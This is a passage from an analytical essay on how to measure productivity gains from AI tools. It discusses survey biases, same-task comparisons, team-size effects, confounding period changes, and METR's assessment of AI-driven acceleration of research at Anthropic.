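The speed figure is higher than the value figure, as Cunningham's argument predicts, but only by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. METR had expected a larger gap. In its example, an academic uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes 4 hours of a 40-hour week and AI doesn't help with the other 36, the speed gain is still 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even though the website hardly matters to the academic's research. One possible reason for the modest gap is that respondents tend to think about speed even when asked about value, which would raise their value answers.

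The reported levels are less trustworthy than the gap between them. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI were probably more likely to do so. The fraction question and the question about time should have given similar results, but the answers differed noticeably. The median for speed also depends somewhat on how strictly METR filters out inconsistent responses. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in its early-2025 trial had overestimated the effect of AI on their task times by about 40 percentage points. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

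METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers to judge what the extra work is worth. A manager may not know how the team spent its time, but does know which of last month's projects the team would have missed if they hadn't been done.

### Eight hundred bug fixes

The 800 bug fixes that Claude made at Anthropic in April 2026 are hard to assess with any of these measures. The engineer in charge estimated them at four years of human work, but nobody would otherwise have done them. They corrected errors in the company's API, the interface through which customers' programs use its models. Anthropic lists them alongside exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup.

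The fixes have no weight in the old basket, since nobody was making them. In the new basket they count as four years of work, by the engineer's estimate. If they came from a team of ten whose other work AI had not changed, the team would have done its usual 10 person-months of work in April plus another 48, a ratio of 5.8. If the estimate should have been two years, the ratio would be 3.4. The whole gain depends on one person's guess about a job that nobody would have started.

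Anthropic left the errors alone when fixing them would have taken an engineer four years, so it presumably expected more from four years of that engineer's other work. This puts a rough ceiling on the value of the fixes. The ceiling is loose, because an engineer's time at a fast-growing AI company is worth a great deal, and perhaps nobody had worked out how long the repair would take. A figure in hours also leaves out the benefit of speed. Customers got all the fixes in one month, whereas a person working through the 800 errors would have finished in 2030, by which time much of the software would have changed.

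A better measure would start from the errors. The fixes cut them by a factor of a thousand, which matters a great deal if one request in a hundred used to fail but hardly at all if one in ten million did. Anthropic could value the work from the number of failed requests and what each failure costs a customer, without guessing anyone's hours. The measure should also count the work only once, because a firm can clear a backlog of old faults only once. A team that reported 5.8 for April could not expect the same backlog to produce that figure again in May.

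### Keeping the task the same

The most direct remedy is to compare performance on the same task before and after AI tools were introduced. METR's experiments let developers choose their own tasks. Because the developers did not know in advance whether they would be allowed to use AI, their choices probably fell somewhere between the tasks they would have chosen before AI and those they would choose with it. METR has considered assigning everyone a set task. Same-task comparisons are harder in firms, which rarely do the same job twice, than in schools, where teachers often set the same assignment every year.

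*Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) uses an assignment from a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University. Students write a program that finds the most influential users in a Twitter network with PageRank, which ranks items by the links between them. The course supplies 60 lines of code, and a solution needs as few as 40 more. The specification stayed the same from autumn 2020 to spring 2025, five semesters up to the release of ChatGPT and five after it, and the same automatic tests marked every attempt. Students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline. The data cover 721 enrolments and 2,066 submissions.

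Nearly every student earned full marks in nine of the ten semesters, all except autumn 2022. But full-mark programs became longer after ChatGPT appeared, and students rewrote much more between attempts. The researchers give two figures for the rise in total lines changed per student from autumn 2022 to spring 2025. One is almost tenfold, and the other is 500 per cent, or sixfold, for the median student. The median number of attempts rose from two to three, and the average attempt improved the score by less.

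Because the task and tests did not change, neither harder assignments nor softer marking can explain the longer programs. This is unusually clean evidence that programs can get longer without doing more. Lines per student would show a gain and finished tasks per student would show none, but neither measure would show whether students worked faster. A student who once needed ten hours and now needs four gets the same full mark, so any gain has to appear as time saved, and nobody recorded the hours.

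The course banned AI on individual work, so the researchers had to infer its use from the pattern of edits. Students could also have obtained old solutions from friends, which becomes easier the longer any assignment stays the same. The researchers think this may explain why edits were shrinking before ChatGPT. Because students could drop one of six projects, 215 of the 936 enrolments never attempted the task.

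Results on other work in the course were mixed. Scores on all individual projects slipped slightly, though half the students were already scoring about 94 per cent or more. Scores rose on a team project that had more room for improvement, in which students build a web service from scratch. The median had varied between 150 and 200 points out of 235, then settled near 200. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI lets a strong student carry a team, but they have not tested this.

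*Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) found no significant difference in assignment scores between cohorts with and without AI. Students could resubmit until their code passed every test, and before AI they could get help from teaching assistants and classmates, so students could earn full marks without AI. A fixed task can show a change in productivity only if it is hard enough that some people fail it, or if someone records how long it takes.

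### A fixed list of open problems

The statement of an unsolved mathematics problem does not change, so a solution in 2026 settles the same question it would have settled in 1995. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted how many of the 100 open problems mentioned most in mathematical papers had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

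The ratio again depends on the base. Thirty-two in six months is a rate of 64 a year, which is 16 times the best earlier year and at least about 70 times the 1992–2025 average. Even the smaller ratio is far larger than chance or a change in the task mix could produce. In a wider list of 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI systems were not simply solving the problems that a single counterexample can settle.

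This is still a count, not an output rate, because it doesn't measure labour. The effort AI spends on each problem can now be partly estimated. OpenAI released 372 results in October after posing about 4,000 problems to a model, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each result cost $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total is $1,100 to $11,000 per result. OpenAI fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent, so each full solution cost perhaps $1,700 to $17,000. There is no such figure for human work. A problem that stood for fifty years took up the time of many people who failed to solve it and published nothing, and some of what they learned helped to solve it later.

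Solved problems also differ in importance. A list of them gives the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models, the same weight as a conjecture that only a few specialists follow.

The method used to compile a list also affects the result. Counting mentions in papers favours problems that are famous or easy to state. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more. OpenAI's October results covered 90 of those 500. ProofAtlas' October edition also marks 243 problems as open with some cases solved, which a count of resolved problems leaves out. The share solved can vary widely between lists. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9 per cent of the 4,000 problems, whereas an earlier OpenAI announcement reported 45 per cent, perhaps on easier problems or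 with more computing.

Hindsight can also bias a list of problems. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which used remembered conjectures to estimate how long problems last, warns that people may remember an old conjecture better if it was solved, and that recent solutions are easier to remember. A famous proof also leads to many papers that mention the problem. An analyst can avoid this by ranking problems using only papers published before the AI results began.

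Running out of tasks is harder to avoid. The mathematician Tao (2026) warned in September that people are using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent unsolved problems, such as finding some absurdly distant digit of pi, but few are worth solving. On djbinder's list, 68 problems remain. At the pace of the past six months they would last about a year, but the pace will probably drop before then because the remaining problems are likely to be harder. A falling count of solved problems in 2027 would then not show whether the tools had become worse. Adding the next most-discussed problems to the list would keep the count going, but later counts would no longer cover the same tasks as earlier ones.

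## When team sizes differ

Output per head can change when a firm rearranges the same people, doing the same tasks, into larger or smaller teams. Dividing a team's output by its headcount corrects for size only if output grows in proportion to headcount, so that six people produce twice as much as three. Otherwise, a comparison between teams of different sizes mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of size. *One Developer Is All You Need*, for example, compared four engineers without AI to one developer with it, so the tools and the team size changed together.

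### Why output may not keep pace with headcount

People who work together have to keep each other informed, and a team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is 3 pairs in a team of three, 15 in a team of six and 45 in a team of ten. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends one of them with each teammate. Each person in a team of three has 38 hours left for their own work, and each person in a team of six has 35. The team's total hours for that work rise with each new member until they reach 420 at 20 members. The 21st member adds nothing, and every member after that lowers the total. Real teams limit this loss by splitting into groups that seldom need to talk.

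People may also try less hard in a large group, where nobody can easily see who did what. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015) traces the study of this problem to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who measured groups of workers pulling on a rope. Each worker achieved less as the group grew. Ringelmann attributed this mainly to poor coordination, but he also suspected that motivation suffered. Psychologists later confirmed that people in groups often leave the effort to others.

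Other effects favour larger teams. Some work takes the same time however many people share it, such as meeting the client or maintaining the testing system. If this work takes 20 hours a week and everyone works 40, a team of three has about 33 hours per person left and a team of six has about 37. A larger team can also divide the labour, so that one person does all the testing and gets good at it.

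Brooks's law, from Frederick Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Brooks gave two reasons: more pairs of people have to coordinate, and newcomers need time to become productive. The second effect fades as the newcomers learn, so a team that has just grown from three to six will produce less than a settled team of six. An analyst should therefore record when people joined as well as the team's size.

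### One exponent for team size

A simple model combines all these effects in one exponent:

output = a × n^b

In this model, a team's output is a × n^b, where n is the headcount and a is what one person would produce alone. Output grows in proportion to headcount if b is 1, more slowly if b is below 1, and faster if b is above 1. Output per head is a × n^(b − 1).

Suppose an earlier cohort worked in teams of six and a later one works in teams of three, with no AI in either. The later teams compare with the earlier ones as follows:

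| b | Total output of a team of three | Output per head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 43 per cent less | 15 per cent more |
| 1.0 | 50 per cent less | the same |
| 1.2 | 56 per cent less | 13 per cent less |

The team-size factor in the ratio of present to past output per head is the present headcount divided by the past headcount, raised to the power b − 1. If team size halved and b = 0.8, an analyst who looked only at output per head would find a 15 per cent gain and might credit it to the later teams' tools. If b = 1.2, the same change in team size would hide a real gain.

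For the developer who replaced four engineers, the ratio of hours per point was about 4.1. Adjusting for the change from four people to one multiplies that ratio by 1.32 if b is 0.8 and by 0.76 if b is 1.2, so the adjusted ratio could be anywhere from 3.1 to 5.4. Most of the gain remains either way, but the uncertainty about b alone is larger than many of the effects that other studies try to measure.

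The model is an approximation, because b can change with team size. In the example with an hour for each teammate, doubling the team from three to six raises its working hours by 84 per cent, which corresponds to a b of 0.88. Doubling it from 10 to 20 raises them by only 35 per cent, or a b of 0.44. An exponent estimated from large teams may therefore be badly wrong for small ones.

### Two opposite answers from open source

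Researchers have tried to measure b in open-source projects, whose repositories are public. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits in each window with the number of people who made them. The average b was about 4/3, so doubling the number of active developers multiplied output by about 2.5.

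They offered two explanations. Commits may trigger further commits, as when one person's change reveals a bug that another person fixes. Or a few people may do most of the work, so a larger group is more likely to include one of them. The effect was weaker in large groups. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) put b at around 1 or less once more than 30 to 50 people were active.

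Scholtes and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from 58 popular projects with more than 580,000 commits. They counted as a team member anyone who had committed in the previous 295 days, because a developer who had been inactive for longer had less than a 10 per cent chance of returning. For output over seven days, they found a b of 0.25 for commits and 0.14 for characters changed, so doubling the team would raise weekly output by only 19 or 10 per cent.

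Much of the disagreement comes from how team membership is defined. Suppose two people make 4 commits in a quiet week, and eight people make 25 in the week before a release. Comparing the two weeks gives a b of about 1.3, which is too high because the release both brought in more people and made each of them busier. The 295-day window can make b too low. If fifty people each correct one spelling mistake in that time and contribute nothing else, the team grows by fifty while its weekly output barely changes.

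Scholtes and colleagues tested part of this objection by removing everyone who had committed only once, and output still grew more slowly than the team. But the size of the decline depended heavily on the divisor. When the 295-day team doubled, commits per team member fell by about 41 per cent, while commits per person active that week fell by about 15 per cent.

They also objected to counting commits at all. A five-day window includes only developers who committed during it, so the number of commits can never fall below the number of developers. Developers in large teams may also split their work into smaller commits to avoid clashing with colleagues.

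The two groups had also picked different projects, and both sides suggested this as an explanation. Of Sornette and colleagues' 164 projects, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes and colleagues had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, checked by running each method on the other group's projects. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than the team:

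| Method | Sornette and colleagues' projects | Scholtes and colleagues' projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues, original | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette and colleagues, all periods kept | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues, original | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues, first 330 days dropped | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The method mattered more than the projects. Gut and Goldman also found a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues fitted a separate slope to each 250-day period and averaged only the slopes that differed from zero with high statistical confidence. Slopes close to zero tend to fail that test, so dropping them raised the average. Gut and Goldman discovered the filter only because they could not reproduce the published figures without it.

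The first months of a project bias the other method. A founder may write code privately for a year and then upload it in a few days. This looks like a few days' work by a team of one, which makes small teams seem too productive. With both corrections, output still grew faster than the team in about 85 per cent of projects by one method and 37 per cent by the other. The definition of the team probably accounts for much of the remaining difference between the methods, though Gut and Goldman did not test this.

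*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), a later study by some of the same researchers as Scholtes's, sampled projects more carefully. It sorted active GitHub projects into ten classes by team size and drew from each, for 201 projects in all. It dropped the largest and smallest 2.5 per cent of commits, which removes many imports, and merged accounts belonging to the same person. Output per person fell as teams grew, although according to Gut and Goldman's summary, teams of fewer than 20 showed slight gains from size.

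Most teams in comparisons of AI tools have fewer than 20 members, so neither 0.25 nor 4/3 is a sensible value of b to use. The open-source projects also depended heavily on volunteers who came and went, whereas a firm assigns its staff. One industrial study reviewed by Scholtes and colleagues, covering 99 European Space Agency projects, found that productivity fell significantly as teams grew. If a small team cannot get a better estimate from its own records, a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for b seems fair. If such a team has halved in size and its output per head has risen by 50 per cent, the gain after adjusting for size is between 31 and 72 per cent.

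### When the tools change the best team size

The adjustment so far has treated team size as a confound, but a firm may shrink its teams because it has the tools. Adjusting for size would then remove part of the tools' effect.

Suppose b is 0.8 and a firm needs six people to produce a fixed amount of software each month. With AI tools that make each person 1.74 times as fast, three people can produce the same amount, so output per head doubles. An analyst who adjusts for team size divides 2 by 1.15 and reports 1.74. That is correct if the firm had already decided to cut its teams for another reason. If it cut them only because the tools let three people do the job, the full doubling is the AI effect, since without the tools it would still need six.

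The output figures are the same whether the teams shrank because of the tools or for another reason, so the analyst has to find out why they shrank. Budget papers and reorganisation dates may help, as may a comparison with any teams in the same firm that did not get the tools. If those teams shrank just as much, the tools are an unlikely cause.

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble gives direct evidence that AI can change how much an extra teammate helps. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports on one-day online workshops held there between May and July 2024. Professionals worked on real problems from their own business units, such as how to persuade customers to try a new form of a product. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research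 and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

The final version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in June 2026, covers 791 professionals and 550 proposals. It gives quality in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI:

| Group | Proposals | Quality | Share in the top tenth of all proposals |
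|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8 per cent |
| Two people, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5 per cent |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7 per cent |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0 per cent |

Adding a second person raised average quality by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. This drop of about 0.2 is suggestive but not conclusive, because a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives it a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. The evidence that one person with AI did better than one person without it is much stronger.

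Dell'Acqua and colleagues also timed the work. Without AI, pairs took about as long as individuals, so a pair used twice the labour. With AI, individuals took 16 per cent less time and pairs 13 per cent less. These figures give three quite different answers for the number of proposals per person-hour:

| Comparison | Ratio of proposals per person-hour | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| One person with AI against one without | 1.2 | +0.37 |
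| Two people with AI against two without | 1.15 | +0.15 |
| One person with AI against two without | 2.4 | +0.13 |

A firm that used to put two people on each proposal and now gives the job to one person with a chatbot could truthfully report the 2.4. Comparing only teams of equal size would give about 1.2 and miss the labour saved by the reorganisation. But the firm could have doubled its proposals per hour of labour by assigning one person without AI, though the proposals would have been slightly worse. How much of the 2.4 is due to the tools therefore depends on whether those worse proposals would have been acceptable.

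The best team size also depends on what the firm wants. Procter & Gamble cared most about finding outstanding ideas, and pairs with AI produced those about twice as often as individuals with AI. That result is based on roughly 19 outstanding proposals from pairs and 12 from individuals, and chance could plausibly explain the gap. If the gap is real, a company that wants a few excellent ideas should keep its pairs, while one that needs many adequate proposals should split them up.

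Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that one-day sessions leave out the coordination and rework of longer projects, and that larger teams may behave differently. Cutting a team from six people to three removes twelve pairs of people who might need to coordinate, compared with one pair when a team goes from two people to one. The experiment cannot show whether AI makes large software teams unnecessary. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked for Procter & Gamble, but this probably had little effect on the scores because participants were randomly assigned and the judges did not know which group they were scoring.

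### Reducing the problem

The simplest remedy is to compare teams of the same size. The student projects that Shakil and colleagues studied come close, since every team had five or six members. Even if all the early teams had six and all the later ones had five, with a b of 0.8 the difference in size would raise output per head by only about 4 per cent. Firms can look for teams that kept their size, but these may be the ones where the tools made least difference, so the analyst should also report the result for all teams.

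If team sizes have changed, the analyst can estimate b from cohorts that worked before the tools arrived. If earlier teams of four averaged 7,000 lines and teams of six averaged 9,700, then b is ln(9,700/7,000) / ln(6/4), or about 0.8. With more than two sizes, b is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of output against the logarithm of team size. Using only earlier cohorts keeps any effect of AI on team size out of the estimate.

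This works only if earlier teams differ enough in size. If they all had five or six members, a 10 per cent error in the ratio of their average outputs would shift b by about 0.5, making the estimate useless. Managers also tend to put more people on bigger projects and on projects in trouble, so a team of ten may have produced a lot because it had more work to do, or little because its project was already going badly. Teachers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning students to teams of different sizes, but few firms would assign staff that way.

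Reporting total output beside output per head shows changes in team size that a single ratio would hide. For example, output per head can rise by 15 per cent while each team produces 43 per cent less. The analyst should also give the average team size for both periods, and show the ratio with and without the team-size adjustment whenever the tools may have caused the change in team size. At an AI laboratory that has hired quickly, the adjusted ratio would be the higher of the two if b were below 1.

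Finally, teams should record hours. Headcount treats someone who gives a team one afternoon a week as a full member, and may count a person on three teams three times. Hours correct both mistakes. If people log meetings separately, the analyst can also see how much time coordination takes and whether it falls when a team gets smaller. Using hours does not remove the effect of team size, though, because hours worked include meetings. If six people need more meetings than three, their output per hour will be lower too, so the analyst still needs an estimate of b.

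## When other things change in the same period

Even when the people, tasks and team sizes match, the comparison is still between two different periods. In the meantime, the firm may have set new targets, bought faster computers or changed how it counts output, and any of these can raise the output ratio without AI. Together, these changes make up the period factor. An analyst can seldom measure it directly, but can get clues to the cause of a rise from its timing and from a group that worked through the same months without the tools.

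### What else changes

Firms often buy AI tools and raise their targets around the same time. Engineers who know that managers are counting merged pull requests can merge more of them by working longer hours or splitting one change into two, with or without AI.

Ordinary tools and computing power improve too. If a firm's automatic tests used to take 40 minutes and now take 10, an engineer who runs them four times a day waits two hours less. An AI laboratory that doubles its stock of chips can run more experiments with the same staff, so output per researcher may rise even if nobody there uses AI to write code.

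A change in reporting can move the ratio suddenly. Suppose a firm merges 1,000 pull requests a month in its main repositories and 300 in others that its dashboard leaves out. Adding the missing repositories raises measured output by 30 per cent, although nobody has done more work. This is the easiest period effect to remove if the old records survive, because the analyst can recalculate the old figures under the new rules.

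The AI tools also change while their names stay the same. Claude Code came out in February 2025 but, by Willison's account, was not a clear help until November. An analyst who looked for a jump in productivity in February might find none and conclude that the tool has no effect. An average over the whole period since the launch would mix weak versions with strong ones and not measure the effect of either.

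### Breaks and averages

Consider three invented firms that all bought an AI tool at the start of the fifth quarter. The table gives their output per engineer:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| Firm B | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
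| Firm C | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 11.5 | 15.5 |

The ratio of the two averages is 1.35 for every firm. But firm A's output was already growing by one unit a quarter and continued at that pace, so there is no sign that its tool had any effect. Firm B's output hardly changed for a year, jumped when the tool arrived and then stayed level.

Growing experience, gradual hiring and most other slow changes cannot produce a jump like firm B's, so a break at the date of a tool's release is better evidence than a difference between two averages. However, a break does not rule out other changes that began on the same date. If firm B's managers announced a new target along with the tool, either could explain the jump.

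At firm C, 25 per cent of the engineers took up the tool in each quarter, and it raised each user's output by 56 per cent. That is much more than the ratio of 1.35 implies, yet the firm's record rises only gradually. From the fourth quarter onwards it looks much like firm A's, and the two can be distinguished only by the flat year beforehand.

When adoption is slow, an analyst can line up each person's record on the month they started using the tool. If output jumps in that month both for people who started in March and for people who started in October, no single event can explain all the jumps.

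### A firm that ordered a doubling

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers obtained its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs showing who used Cursor or Claude Code each month.

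For their estimates they kept the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 took up AI tools and 113 never did. The same records produce very different ratios:

| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| All active developers, April 2026 against January–April 2025 | 2.09 |
| The 246 developers active in both periods | 2.15 |
| Months after the order against months before it, allowing for AI use | 1.10 |
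| A developer's output on starting to use AI, against colleagues in the same months | 1.12 |
| The same, plus the gain that came with accumulated use by April 2026 | 1.46 |

The company almost exactly met its target ten months after the order. The gain didn't come from a change of staff, since the people who stayed gained just as much as the average (second row). The last two rows come from a model with constants for each developer and each month, like the one for Microsoft's engineers, so they leave out anything that affected everybody at once, including the order.

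The effect of the order alone can only be inferred, because we cannot observe the same company with the order but without AI tools. The rise of 10 per cent after June 2025 is small, and it includes the effect of anything else that began around then. The engineers also did not meet the target by splitting their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. They worked on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, but He and colleagues attribute at most a fifth of the gain to the extra days.

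The last row does not cover a large part of the rise. The remainder is a factor of about 1.43 (2.09 divided by 1.46), and it reached AI users and non-users alike, mostly in early 2026. Some of it may still be due to AI, through review bots that checked everybody's code or tools that left no trace in the logs. Some may be due to the order, because the twelve months were due to end in June 2026 and a push to hit the target before the deadline would have shown up in those same months. He and colleagues conclude that AI raised the company's output by a factor between about 1.5 and 2.09, and that their data cannot narrow the range.

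Even the 1.5 estimate is uncertain. Most of it comes from the link between output and accumulated use, but developers who ship more code also accumulate AI-written lines faster because of it. Two other methods, which compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, though the 18 per cent could be due to chance. Both estimates are probably too low, because these methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the period rather than to AI tools.

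The effects of the order and the tools are also hard to separate in principle. Most engineers took up Claude Code in the wave that followed the email, and without the email they might have done so later or used it less. A firm deciding whether to issue such an order should count the gains from adoption that the order brought forward, but a measure of the tools' own effect should leave out whatever the order achieved by pressure alone.

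The share of pull requests that only undo an earlier one fell slightly while output doubled. This is reassuring about sudden failures but is a weak test of quality, because the company changed how it checked code in the same period. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. With less human review, some faults may not have been found by April 2026.

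A tool can also change a lot while keeping the same name. In these records, average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 the following April, and Anthropic released three new models in that time. To find out whether the new models helped, the researchers checked whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after each release, and found that they did not. But the logs do not record which model a developer used, and only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, so the check could easily have missed a real improvement.

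### How fast Anthropic improves its models

METR's November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), compares how fast Anthropic as a whole now improves its models with how fast it used to. METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use.

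The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one growth rate to the scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to later scores. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio differs from an output ratio because METR divided progress by time, not labour. It would rise if Anthropic doubled its research staff and nothing else changed.

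Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. So a reader who accepts every benchmark score could still believe that the pace of progress had risen by 10 per cent or had nearly tripled.

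The choice of baseline also matters, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 that may make the later rise look larger than it is. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would be some reason to prefer the Anthropic-only figure.

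A single large jump can look like a faster trend if the record stops soon after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, notes that the public models alone would fit one step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. METR could also include unreleased models, which it dated by the day when most of Anthropic's staff could use them. These models make the single-step explanation much harder to defend, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A continued climb is better evidence of a lasting change than one step, but it does not identify the cause.

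Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They relied on interviews and internal data as well as the index.

METR then had to decide how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Hiring was harder to rule out, since one researcher said it was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

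METR treated informal polls on the company's chat system as very loose evidence. In them, staff said on average that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The gap between 12 and 2 does not necessarily mean that staff were wrong. The polls probably reflect speed on the tasks people now choose to do, and an experiment that takes an afternoon to write may still have to wait for computing time.

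That wait is the basis of the main published objection to the 80 per cent. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) separates the computing power that trains a finished model from the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli borrows a simple model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

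If AI makes each researcher as productive as two, the company has twice as many ideas to test and good reason to double its research computing too. If it does, progress doubles, but AI alone accounts for a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra chips account for the other 2^0.45, or 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, AI's share is 55 per cent. Taking 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent gives 44 per cent, which is why Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

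The argument depends on Anthropic having expanded its research computing in step with the productivity of its staff. If it could not get enough chips to do so, more of the gain is due to AI. Whether the added chips count as an effect of AI depends on the question, much as with a firm that shrinks its teams because of its tools. If the company bought them only because AI had filled its queue of experiments, a forecast of what AI will do to research should include their effect, but an estimate of what AI would achieve with a fixed number of chips should not.

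Outsiders can't settle the matter because the contract let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. It reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the missing parts. METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

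### The threshold of two

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the doubling is plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

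Both conditions address problems in comparing with the past. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its standard, which guards against a slow year in the baseline and gives a lower ratio than an average would. The condition about causes is meant to separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same period. If METR is right that the rate doubled and that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would raise the rate to 1.8 times the baseline, if the effects simply add. Tadepalli's share of 44 per cent would give about 1.4.

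According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speedup from AI as significant but less than double. METR read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

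METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The uncertainty range, as wide as 1.3 to 3, was too wide to show whether the company was above or below two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

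### Subtracting the period

METR could not compare Anthropic with a similar company that did not use AI in 2026. When some people do not have the tools, an analyst can use their results to estimate the period factor and remove it. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group without the tools from the change over the same period in a group that got them.

In an invented firm, some teams got AI tools at the start of the year and others did not:

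| Output per engineer per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the tools | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Teams without | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +4 |

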